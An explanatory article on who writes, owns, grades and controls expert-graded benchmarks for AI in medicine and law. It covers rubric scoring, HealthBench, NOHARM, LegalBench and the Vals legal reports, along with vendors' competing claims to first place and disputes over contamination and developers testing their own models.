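# Who controls the expert-graded tests for AI in medicine, law, finance and engineering

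## What are expert-graded tests, and what does it mean to control them?

An expert-graded test set is a collection of tasks whose correct answers or marks come from people qualified in the field. Doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and engineers provide these answers or marks to test AI systems that give advice in their professions, where an outsider often cannot tell a correct answer from one that only seems correct. AI developers use the results to find faults and advertise progress, while hospitals, banks and law firms use them to choose products. Esposito and Zhang (2026) write in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that regulators increasingly rely on test scores when they sort AI systems by risk and authorise their use.

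Whoever writes, keeps or runs these tests therefore has some influence over which AI products reach patients and clients. Whether experts and their professional bodies could use that influence to hold AI companies to account depends on who owns the tests and what is kept secret, and both vary by profession.

Coverage is uneven across occupations. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data, found tests for 208 of 923 US occupations in *A benchmark map of the US economy*. The tests cover 5 of 7 legal occupations and 19 of 56 in architecture and engineering, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor started from a list of 29 tests, so the true figures are probably higher.

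### From answer keys to rubrics

AI researchers usually call such a test a benchmark. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with a scoring procedure. Each task is a test item. In the simplest design, every item has an answer key, the answer that counts as right, and a computer program compares the AI system's reply with it.

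*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) is a test of this kind, based on rules that Australian doctors must follow, such as who qualifies for a subsidised medicine or a funded vaccine. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote 142 short scenarios with one checkable answer each, and a program marked the replies of 28 AI models by exact match. No doctor had to read the replies, so all the professional judgement went into the answer keys. If a key is wrong, careful marking cannot correct the error. Epstein had to change the key for a scenario on acute rheumatic fever after release because it did not match the current guideline.

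Multiple-choice questions work in the same way. *Beyond MedQA* (2025), a review of medical tests, notes that they are easy to mark, but that a model guessing at random among four options still scores 25%. It also treats questions without options as closer to what happens in a clinic.

Clients and patients seldom ask multiple-choice questions. If someone asks whether to sue a former employer, several quite different answers would be acceptable, and an answer that is right in nearly every line may still contain one piece of ruinous advice. McKinney and colleagues note that free text may have no single correct output. Grading it takes someone who knows the work, because the grader has to recognise a good answer in unfamiliar wording, notice what it leaves out and decide how much an error matters.

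It is less clear how much the format changes the result. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) cites an experiment in which the performance of medical models fell by 39.43% when the answer options were removed. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026) tested 23 models on questions about hospital discharge summaries and found a correlation of about 0.95 between multiple-choice and free-text scores. These findings can both be true, because models can finish in roughly the same order in both formats even if they all do much worse without options. Multiple choice may be good enough for ranking models, but a hospital that wants to know how often a system's written advice is wrong needs to have written advice graded.

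Experts can do that marking directly. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 practising US physicians compared pairs of answers to 620 real clinical questions without knowing which AI system had produced each answer. These comparisons show which answer physicians prefer, but not whether either is good enough, and physicians must make new comparisons when a new model comes out. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) says free-text tests are hard to run at scale because they depend on expert labour.

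A rubric saves much of that labour. It is a list of weighted criteria, written by experts, that someone else can use to mark an open-ended answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to school and university assessment. Some rubrics are used to mark an answer on several broad qualities, and others break it down into statements that are either true or false of it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of legal and financial advice, uses true-or-false statements. The company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals, who wrote the test's 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, each criterion weighted from −10 to +10.

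When criteria are this narrow, an AI model can do the grading, reading one criterion at a time and deciding whether the answer meets it. Akyürek and colleagues compared several grader models with human experts and picked one that agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Grader models also make mistakes that a human grader would not. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, tested its grader model on a set of blank answers. On 14 of 30 items, the model counted the blank answer as a refusal to help and applied the penalty for refusing, so the criterion had to be reworded.

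### How a rubric becomes a score

Akyürek and colleagues borrow their formula from HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. For each answer:

score = (weights of the good criteria met − weights of the faults committed) ÷ (all the positive weights on offer)

Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can evict her on ten days' notice, and a lawyer has written three criteria for the reply.

| Criterion | Weight | Finding | Points |
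|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct notice period | +7 | met | 7 |
| Explains how to contest the eviction in court | +5 | not met | 0 |
| Advises her to stop paying rent | −6 | fault committed | −6 |

The answer scores 7 − 6 = 1 point out of a possible 12, or about 8%. Without the bad advice about rent, it would have scored 7 out of 12, or 58%. An answer containing only the bad advice would score −50%.

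The weights are a matter of opinion. A lawyer who thought the rent advice a smaller mistake, worth −2, would have given the same reply 42%. The arithmetic is also a choice, and a percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced it. Akyürek and colleagues average all the answers and only then raise a negative total to zero, whereas *EvidenceAgentBench* raises each negative item to zero before averaging. A system with one perfect answer and one at −50% would get 25% by the first method and 50% by the second. For some comparisons, Akyürek and colleagues also use a rescaled score, which measures where an answer falls between the worst possible total and the best. On that scale the tenant's answer is 7 points above the minimum of −6, out of a range of 18, so its score rises from 8% to 39%.

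### Five kinds of control

People who speak of controlling a test may have any of five different powers in mind.

The most obvious form of control is writing the test items, including their answer keys, rubrics and weights. Esposito and Zhang observe that a benchmark's maker decides which abilities to measure, how hard to make the questions and when to retire them, so a maker with a product to sell can make it look good without falsifying any scores. Experts rarely have this power to themselves. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, argue that only an authority in the field can say what "correct" means, but that a working benchmark also needs a machine-learning engineer, a statistician and a software developer. A medical society without those skills has to find a partner, who will probably want a say in the test.

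Marking the answers is a separate form of control. It belongs to the people who apply the rubric or, if a model applies it, to whoever chooses that model and writes its instructions.

The custodian of a test set then stores it and decides who may see it. If test items or answers end up in a model's training data, which is called contamination, the model's score rises without any gain in skill. Truong, Wang and colleagues recall in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that OpenAI's GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older puzzles from a programming contest site and none of ten recent ones. Many custodians therefore keep private test data, meaning items and answers they withhold from the developers whose systems they test. Epstein, for example, published 30 items and held back 112.

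All of this requires access to the system being tested, which its owner can grant or refuse. Epstein could test general-purpose models because their makers sell access to anyone. The study did not cover the clinical software that doctors use, and in Epstein's experience a practice rarely learns which model its software runs on. Even with open access, Epstein had to drop one model because the service hosting it rejected all 284 requests, apparently for technical reasons, though a deliberate refusal would have had the same effect.

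Last, someone decides what a score permits. Epstein set a pass threshold of 90% before the first run and raised it to 95% after seeing results, arguing that one error in ten is too many for rules that govern subsidies or vaccines. The best model scored 92.7%, with an uncertainty range of 87.1% to 96.0%, so it doesn't clearly pass or fail at either threshold. Epstein calls the 95% threshold a personal judgement, not a standard, and no hospital or software company has to follow it.

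An invented case shows how different organizations can hold these powers. A city wants a chatbot to answer tenants' questions about eviction. Housing lawyers at the state bar association write 200 questions with rubrics. A data firm pays twelve attorneys by the hour to mark the answers. A law school stores the questions and runs the test. The chatbot's vendor, which builds on a large developer's model, lends the school an account. The city's purchasing office then decides that a score of 80% is enough for a one-year trial.

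If the bar association thinks 80% is too low, it can refuse to write more questions, but it cannot stop the purchase. The vendor can end the testing by closing the account. The developer can update the underlying model a week later, after which the score applies only to the old version.

### The parties, and who speaks for a profession

Eight kinds of organisation recur in medicine, law, finance and engineering.

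- Regulators are public authorities that can permit, restrict or forbid a product or a person's practice.
- Licensing exam boards write and run the exams that people must pass to enter a profession, so they already know how to keep questions secure.
- Membership societies represent practitioners, and many also publish the guidelines from which test writers take their answers.
- Universities employ many of the researchers who build and publish benchmarks.
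- Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build AI models and test them in-house.
- Vendors sell AI products to a profession, often on top of another company's model.
- Data firms, among them Scale AI, Mercor and micro1, hire experts to write and mark training and test material for clients.
- Buyers, such as hospitals, law firms and banks, choose the products and can ask for test results before they pay.

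Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that developers cannot credibly grade their own work and that regulators can order tests but rarely know enough to design them. Their diagnosis is reasonable, though they have an interest in it because their employer, Forum AI, offers to fill the gap they describe.

A professional body is any organisation that represents, examines, licenses or disciplines members of a profession, such as an exam board or a membership society. A body's endorsement is different from the work of one of its members. When a college of surgeons adopts a rubric, it puts the profession's name to the standard and can later withdraw that name. A surgeon who writes the same rubric on a freelance contract is paid for the hours worked, but does not give the rubric the profession's backing.

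Freelancers do much of the expert work in AI testing. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise that rate for attorneys, and that platforms like Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies that need their judgement to teach and grade models. Scale AI chose its 182 professionals through résumé checks and qualification tests, but the company decided which tasks to publish and which to withhold. The experts may not know whom they are working for. 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them", 2026) describes a former journalist whom Mercor hired to write model answers and lists of criteria. Her managers called the customer only "the client", and the project stopped two days after she joined.

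Good experts are scarce, which raises their pay. Esposito and Zhang examined pay for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1's platform and found that they earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and 35 to 50% more for the hardest tasks and rarest credentials. This scarcity gives individual experts some bargaining power, which they use to get higher fees, but it gives their profession no say in what the client does with the test. Daniel and colleagues, writing about Latin America, think that a healthcare benchmark needs the profession's authority behind it before it can shape purchasing and practice, and that the institutions there that could lend that authority have not yet organised to do so.

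### Scores and certificates

A benchmark score does not certify an AI system, however good the experts behind the test. The International Organization for Standardization's page *conformity assessment* describes testing as determining one or more characteristics of a product, as a laboratory does with a blood sample. The page describes certification as an independent body's written assurance that the product meets specific requirements. *Certification*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, extends the definition to people, the form most familiar in the professions. For example, a law graduate with a high mark on the bar exam still cannot represent clients until a court admits her.

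Certifying an AI system would mean that a body with recognised authority decides the system meets a stated standard for a stated use. Even a well-founded pass mark does not amount to certification. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, derives its threshold from physicians' own answers but does not present it as a general threshold for clinical safety. Epstein writes that *AusClinBench* "does not license any model for clinical use". A general practitioner can write a fair test of the rules but has no legal authority to approve a product.

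## Who writes and owns the medical tests?

Medicine has organisations with the authority that Epstein lacked, including exam boards with many questions written by doctors and already tried on candidates. But developers and universities own the AI tests that developers and hospitals cite most. Professional societies have mostly supplied material for tests or rules for using AI, and few have built tests of their own.

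### Exam boards

Most doctors who want to practise in the United States have to pass the US Medical Licensing Examination, which the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) runs with the Federation of State Medical Boards. NBME publishes sample questions and sells practice tests, but it keeps the live questions secret.

Jin and colleagues built MedQA from exam and practice questions already in circulation and described it in *What Disease Does This Patient Have?* (2021). It has 12,723 questions in English and more from mainland China and Taiwan. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and asks for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. MedQA became a standard test of AI's medical knowledge, but the National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME) did not choose its questions and does not maintain its answer key. A MedQA score is therefore not a score on the licensing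 exam itself, though some developers may present it as one.

Tests of this kind have also become too easy for current models. The InclusionMed Collaboration, a group of mostly Chinese researchers, collected 388 medical benchmarks for *InclusionMed* (2026) and reran the eight most promising on eight current models. The group dropped three tests of medical knowledge because the scores had bunched near the top. One of the three grew out of work by Katz and colleagues, who in 2024 compared GPT-4's scores with the official scores of doctors sitting Israel's specialist exams.

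The UK's medical royal colleges, which examine specialists, also restrict access to their exam papers. In a 2022 *BMJ* study, Shelmerdine and colleagues tested whether an AI system could pass the radiologists' fellowship exam. In the part they studied, a candidate reads 30 X-rays in 35 minutes and must get 27 right. The researchers did not have the college's own images, so they assembled ten mock papers and gave them to a commercial AI product and to 26 radiologists who had passed the real exam within the past year.

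The AI averaged 79.5% accuracy and passed two of the ten mock papers. It did this well only because the researchers left out images it was not designed to read. The radiologists averaged 84.8% and passed an average of four papers. They had all recently passed the real exam, so the mock papers were probably harder. The study compares the AI fairly with the radiologists, but it doesn't show whether the AI would have passed the college's exam. Testing it on ten of the college's retired papers would have come much closer to answering that.

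### OpenAI's tests

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a medical test that uses conversations instead of exam questions. The company said many existing tests were unrealistic, poorly checked against expert opinion, or too easy to show further progress, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries produced 5,000 conversations and 48,562 rubric criteria, about ten per conversation. The conversations span 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, and OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 grades the responses.

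The physicians contributed their medical judgement as individuals, and OpenAI made nearly every other decision. It selected the conversations, chose the grader model, ran the first comparison and announced the result. It gave up some control by publishing the test data and grading code, so anyone can rerun the test and any developer can train on it, deliberately or by accident.

OpenAI's o3 led the first HealthBench results with 60%, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 with 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 with 52%. OpenAI later reported 67.2% for GPT-5. *InclusionMed* left HealthBench out of its index because by late 2026 the test no longer separated models well enough to be useful there.

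OpenAI also compared its models with doctors. Physicians could improve replies from its September 2024 models by editing them, while physicians who wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians. The company cautioned that doctors do not normally answer medical questions in a chat style. A doctor might reply in two sentences and examine the patient the next morning, but a rubric with ten criteria favors the written answer that makes the most correct points.

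HealthBench Professional, from April 2026, is closer to doctors' own work. Its 525 cases are requests that clinicians might put to an AI system about a consultation, a document or a research question, and at least three physicians settled the rubrics. OpenAI made the test hard on purpose. Doctors wrote about a third of the examples while trying to expose weaknesses in the models, and the company over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, judging difficulty partly by how its own models had done. This time the physicians who wrote answers for comparison had unlimited time and access to the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

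| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

OpenAI's headline result was the 15-point lead over physicians held by the product in the first row, which OpenAI launched on the same day as the test. The product adds a clinical search function and other features to the model. GPT-5.4 alone led the physicians by 4.4 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched them. The Decoder notes that nobody can tell how much of the product's extra 11 points comes from its clinical features rather than from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

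Doctors with plenty of time and a browser earned fewer rubric points than the product, so haste cannot explain their lower score. But several physicians pooling their views will usually list more points than one physician thinks to write down, which lowers the score of anyone working alone. The choice of cases probably favors the doctors, because OpenAI picked many cases that AI models, including its own, had failed. Such a sample can't show how the doctors or the product would do on an ordinary day in a clinic, and none of the scores measure how often an answer would have hurt someone.

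Because OpenAI published the test, outsiders could check the ranking on newer models. *InclusionMed* reran HealthBench Professional and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest in all six specialties it names, including surgery and psychiatry. It also ran PhysicianBench, another group's test, in which a model has to find information in electronic patient records, place orders and document its work. On that test, GPT-6 Astra finished seventh among the top ten models in *InclusionMed*'s overall index, completing 46% of cases, compared with 62% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

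These results don't prove that OpenAI's test favours OpenAI's models, because writing a good answer and working through a patient's record are different skills. But they mean a hospital relying on that test alone could choose the wrong system for record-keeping. The people who did the checking also have commercial ties, as about twenty of the InclusionMed collaborators work at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company that develops AI models.

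### NOHARM and other university tests

Universities with teaching hospitals have records of real questions from doctors and the replies from specialists. Privacy rules make these records hard for an AI company to obtain. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) turned such records into a test for harmful advice. The team, led from Stanford and Harvard, published a thoroughly revised version in July 2026.

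The test cases came from 4,356 electronic consultations in Stanford's health system, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. Three physicians picked 149 candidates, and physicians then rewrote details that might have identified anyone. Specialists corrected and approved 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. For each case, they also chose ten changes that should not affect the right advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The resulting 1,000 variants are used to check how easily such changes affect a system's advice.

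AI models helped write the rubrics. The researchers asked eight models for good and bad recommendations on each case and got 17,278 suggestions. After merging duplicates, they had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then independently rated each action, producing 12,747 ratings.

The rating scale runs from 1 to 9. A 9 means that omitting the action could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking the action could cause severe harm. Actions rated 4 to 6 count neither for nor against a system. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

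Two fractions make up the main score. Precision is the share of a system's recommendations that the experts considered appropriate, and recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended. Both give mild, moderate and severe items weights of 1, 8 and 24. Apart from a correction for long answers, the score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, weighted severe, moderate and mild. A system recommends the severe and mild actions, misses the moderate one, and adds a mildly harmful suggestion. Its precision is 25/26, its recall is 25/33, and its F1 score is 85%. If it had recommended the moderate action and missed the severe one, its F1 score would have been 42%.

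Wu and colleagues report on 20 general-purpose models and four clinical tools, which search medical literature before answering. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

OpenAI reports far better safety figures for its own product. Before launching ChatGPT for Clinicians, it had doctors test 6,924 conversations, and they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. The two results are compatible, because a reply can omit a test the patient needs even if everything it includes is true and harmless. Wu and colleagues count this omission as an error. Their grader model is also strict, and often marks an action as missing when the reply only implies it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up,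 which a doctor might add unprompted. Their harm rates therefore describe what could happen if a doctor treated the reply as a complete consultation and followed it exactly.

The universities control the test items but depend on companies for access to their products. The researchers asked several makers of clinical tools for a connection that would let a program submit the cases, and asked them to keep no copies. They withheld about 70% of the material from publication. One company said it had been updating its product when the team tested it by hand, and asked for a second attempt. The team published both results. ARISE, the research network behind the test, now runs a public leaderboard. According to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, developers enter by submitting a connection to their model and accepting a submission agreement, so a company that expects to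 do badly can choose not to enter.

NOHARM is academically owned, but one of its senior authors discloses consulting work as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, whose parent company's models are among those tested. NOHARM's main funding came from foundations, universities and the US National Institutes of Health.

Stanford researchers also lead MedHELM, which Bedi and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. It contains about 35 benchmarks, organised around 121 tasks that 29 clinicians helped define. Some datasets are public, while others contain hospital records that outsiders can see only with permission or not at all. OpenAI pointed to MedHELM, where its models also rank at the top, in response to the objection that it had tested its own models on its own benchmark.

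### Two claims to first place

Makers of clinical tools also value a university's name. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026), a press release of 28 July, says the company "ranks #1 again" on NOHARM, ahead of its rivals OpenEvidence, Doximity and Glass Health. It reports an F1 score of 86.15% for AMBOSS and a severe-error rate of 2.9%, which matches the lowest in the study.

The ranking lists the scores accurately, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in severe errors among the four clinical tools, so AMBOSS's lead on that measure may be luck. AMBOSS had earlier advertised the highest overall score among 31 systems in the first version of NOHARM, but the five or six best systems in that version were statistically indistinguishable on severe harm.

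AMBOSS's press release also cites the July study's randomised trial of 101 physicians as evidence that clinicians do better with high-quality AI, but the researchers supplied OpenAI's GPT-5.4, not an AMBOSS product. In one part of the trial, physicians could choose their own tools, and only some of those tools were associated with better answers.

Doximity, an online network for doctors, had published its own announcement two weeks earlier, *Doximity Outranks OpenEvidence, Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study* (Mullie, 2026). The page's web address contains the words "ranked 1 overall for safety", but in the text Mullie, the company's head of medical AI, says only that Doximity's product outperformed OpenEvidence and leading general-purpose models. Mullie gives no score and does not mention AMBOSS.

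If AMBOSS had the lowest severe-error rate of any system, Doximity did not lead on that measure, though it may have led on another, or on the live leaderboard at an earlier date. The makers of all four clinical tools could claim a share of first place on severe errors. In October Doximity published almost the same article again under the name of its chief medical officer, with the title *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* (Phull, 2026). This version no longer mentions OpenEvidence in the headline or the text, and gives no reason for the change.

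Mullie credits the result partly to Doximity's system of having physicians review AI answers. NOHARM can't confirm that, because the researchers tested finished products and did not compare Doximity's tool with and without the reviews.

### The *Nature Medicine* dispute

Both companies told customers that AI built for medicine beats general-purpose AI. Another university team found the opposite in the same year. Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* in *Nature Medicine*. The journal also published the reviewers' comments and the team's replies in a *Peer Review File*, which shows how much the study changed during review.

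The first draft compared GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 questions from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench. GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers. One reviewer objected that OpenAI had built HealthBench, the grader and one of the best-performing systems. The reviewer argued that even if no test items had leaked into training, a model tuned to the same ideas of a good answer would have an advantage. A second reviewer thought it very likely that OpenAI had used inside knowledge of HealthBench while developing later models.

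Contamination was the other main complaint. Both benchmarks were public, and the models could have seen every test in the draft. The editor told the authors it was particularly important to resolve contamination and add a blinded evaluation by clinicians.

Researchers at NYU Langone built a test from 100 anonymised questions that clinicians had typed into the hospital's private version of GPT during routine care. Six AI systems answered each question. Twelve US physicians marked the answers from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. Three physicians marked each answer, producing 1,800 sets of marks.

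The newer general-purpose models in the final version did best, with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaging 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 3.52. Google's free AI search summaries scored 3.27, slightly above OpenEvidence at 3.24 and UpToDate at 3.17. All twelve physicians ranked the general-purpose models above the clinical tools, although they often gave the same answer different marks. The systems did not differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

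For the HealthBench part, the authors replaced the single grader with a panel of three models from different companies. The first reviewer still objected because those same models were being tested, and wrote, "We are being played by the tech companies." The authors agreed to treat the physicians' marks as their main evidence and HealthBench as a supplement.

The private questions largely resolve the complaint about contamination, but the comparison is still uneven. Clinicians had chosen to ask a GPT model these questions, so the sample may favour what general-purpose chatbots handle well. The researchers also accessed the general-purpose models directly but had to type questions into the clinical tools' websites, because those tools had no connection for automated testing. One reviewer objected that hidden instructions and length limits on a website could affect the answers. The researchers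 replied that the vendors had given them no other way to access the tools.

NOHARM gives some support to that objection. Wu and colleagues tested some clinical products both by hand and through a direct connection, and the results by hand were worse in every case. They ran the two sets of tests at different times, so updates may explain part of the gap.

Differences in marking may explain more of the disagreement. OpenEvidence, the only clinical tool known to be in both studies, scored worst with the NYU physicians on clarity, averaging 2.84, and NOHARM does not mark clarity. But the NYU physicians also left more notes about missing content and safety-critical omissions for OpenEvidence than for any of the general-purpose models, which is hard to reconcile with the clinical tools' low omission rates on NOHARM. The notes were optional, though, and there were only about a hundred. On this evidence,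 a hospital cannot assume that either kind of product is generally safer, and vendors of both kinds can cite a respectable university study in their favour.

### What the medical societies hold

Radiology has more experience with commercial AI than most specialties, and its US professional body, the American College of Radiology, has concentrated on how hospitals use the products. In 2024 the college launched ARCH-AI, a programme recognising hospitals and imaging centres that follow its recommended practices for choosing, checking and monitoring AI. This recognition does not approve any product or replace a regulator's clearance.

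The college also runs Assess-AI, a registry that collects results from AI products in daily use. Participating sites submit the software's findings with information from the radiologist's report, and can compare their figures with those of other sites. Unlike a fixed test set, the registry can show that a product has become less accurate since a hospital bought it. But the radiologist's report is a weaker answer key, because the radiologist may have seen the AI's finding before writing the report, so agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. The registry also depends on hospitals volunteering their data.

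The Massachusetts Medical Society owns some of the most widely used source material for medical AI tests because it publishes the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For decades the journal has printed difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, each with a final diagnosis and a discussion by experts. The *InclusionMed* team adapted 312 of them into a diagnostic test by removing the diagnosis and asking each model to supply it. The team calls the test private and does not share the adapted cases, but the original reports, with the answers, are in the journal's archive, and models may have been trained on them.

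Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 of the journal's cases into simulated consultations for *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). A doctor or an AI system starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. A separate AI model releases each finding only on request. The physicians diagnosed about 20% of the cases correctly, but they had to work without reference material. That restriction was unfair, because doctors facing a rare disease don't have to work from memory.

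Microsoft published a new study in *Science* in October 2026 in which physicians could consult references. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that its system MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the journal, against 36% for the physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%, a smaller but still large gap. The emergency cases matter more for everyday care, because the journal prints cases for their difficulty and generalists would normally refer such patients to a specialist.

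The medical society's journal provided the hard cases and their diagnoses. Microsoft, which was testing its own system, decided how to simulate the consultations and what help the physicians could use.

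## Who writes and owns the legal tests, and who may test legal AI products?

Researchers who doubted OpenAI's medical scores could rerun its tests on other companies' models. Legal AI is harder for outsiders to check because there are fewer public tests, and the companies that sell the best-known products to lawyers decide who may use those products and, in some cases, whether test results become public.

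### Why legal tests are hard to build

A legal answer can be right in one county and wrong in the next. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, *PNAS*, July 2026) contrasts this with medicine, where whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia doesn't depend on where the patient lives. State and local law both govern evictions, and either can change when a legislature or court acts. Testing a chatbot's eviction advice properly might therefore take a new answer key for every county every year. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, so ten questions for each would mean checking over 30,000 answers a year.

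Lawyers also disagree about what good work is. They have no accepted measure of a good contract, and a brief that persuades one judge may irritate another. A fair test needs several graders for each answer, to average out their tastes.

The most realistic questions are in client files, which lawyers generally can't share. NOHARM drew on thousands of real consultations from one health system, but academics who study law rarely see what lawyers ask their AI tools. Confidentiality rules can also stop vendors from seeing how clients use their products, so a vendor's in-house test may rest on a guess about real use.

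Even published law is partly behind a paywall. American lawyers find cases mainly through databases owned by Thomson Reuters (Westlaw) and LexisNexis. Both companies also sell AI research tools, so a tester may need a subscription from the company under test to check whether a cited case supports an answer.

Vals AI, a US company that tests AI systems, estimated that marking all the answers for its first legal report by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours.

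### Where the questions come from

The best-known legal test questions are the multiple-choice bar exam questions used by most US states. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, a non-profit, writes and owns them. Like the medical board, it keeps questions still in use secret and offers older ones for practice. AI researchers have mostly used practice questions like these, including some from commercial prep courses.

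In August 2022 a group led from Stanford asked lawyers to contribute tests. The resulting benchmark, *LegalBench*, has 162 tasks from 36 sources (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023). Some were existing datasets in a new format, some came from legal scholars' unpublished research, and contributors wrote the rest for the project. The project had 40 contributors, according to its web page, *A collaboratively built large language model benchmark for legal reasoning*. The lawyers who supplied tasks became co-authors on the LegalBench paper.

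LegalBench items are typically short. In one, Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, and the model must say whether the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law governs the contract. The answer is the code, because it covers sales of movable goods. Of the 162 tasks, 112 have two possible answers and only seven require free-form writing. Guha and colleagues left out questions on which reasonable lawyers differ, and acknowledge that the tasks lean towards American law and contracts.

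These choices avoid most of the difficulties above. LegalBench needs no client files and little marking by lawyers, and anyone can run it. But its scores are weak evidence of whether a model gives good advice, and they no longer separate the leading models. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* put Claude Fable 5 first on 1 October 2026 with 88.56%, and the model in 38th place had 84.07%. The questions have also been public since 2023, so developers may have trained their models on them.

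Companies own the newer and harder tests. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* describes 262 immigration questions that experts wrote and Vals owns. Claude Fable 5.1 has the top score on that test, 75.44%, compared with its 88.51% on LegalBench. Scale AI owns the legal questions in PRBench.

Vendors also write tests. Harvey, a legal AI start-up, has BigLaw Bench, modelled on the work of large law firms, and Thomson Reuters has CoCoBench. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) argues that a high score means little if the tasks don't resemble legal work. Alexander also describes experienced attorneys reviewing Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel product on 50 complex tasks. The argument is sound, but Alexander is the Thomson Reuters vice president responsible for CoCounsel's reliability.

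### The Vals reports

Vals AI's two legal reports are the closest the legal profession has to a common test of commercial products. For the first, in February 2025, eight law firms, four of them anonymous, supplied more than 500 sample questions with ideal answers and marking criteria. Cognia Law, a legal services company, found lawyers to answer the same questions without generative AI. The lawyers had two weeks to work through documents as long as 900 pages, and they thought they were doing ordinary client work. An AI model then marked every answer.

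Vals AI reported these scores, in per cent:

| Task | Lawyers | CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | Vincent AI (vLex) | Harvey | Oliver (Vecflow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from documents | 71.1 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 64.0 |
| Answering questions about documents | 70.1 | 89.6 | 72.7 | 94.8 | 74.0 |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 77.2 | 58.9 | 72.1 | 62.4 |
| Redlining (proposing contract changes) | 79.7 | – | 53.6 | 65.0 | – |
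| Analysing transcripts | 53.7 | – | 64.8 | 77.8 | – |
| Writing chronologies | 80.2 | 78.0 | – | 80.2 | 66.9 |
| Researching company filings | 70.1 | – | – | – | 55.2 |

On each of four tasks, at least one product beat the lawyers. The lawyers won clearly on redlining and company filings, and tied with Harvey on chronologies. Some basic failures don't show up in the averages. When asked to extract any text about disclaimers of warranties, no product found all three relevant clauses, though each found at least one.

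The table has blanks because vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw from any of them before publication. Harvey withdrew from the task on company filings and vLex from the one on chronologies. After Vals had written its report, LexisNexis withdrew from all three tasks it had entered. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025) quotes the company as saying that "the timing didn't work". That may be true, but a vendor with poor results could say the same, so readers can't tell whether a blank hides a low score.

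Choosing tasks also helps with advertising. Thomson Reuters' *Benchmarking and evaluating AI solutions in legal work* tells customers that CoCounsel beat the lawyers by more than ten points on each of its four tasks. According to the table, CoCounsel won by only 2.1 points on data extraction and lost by 2.2 on chronologies. It led by far more than ten points on the other two tasks, and by 11.6 points on the average of all four. The mistake may have come from an ambiguous sentence in Vals's own summary.

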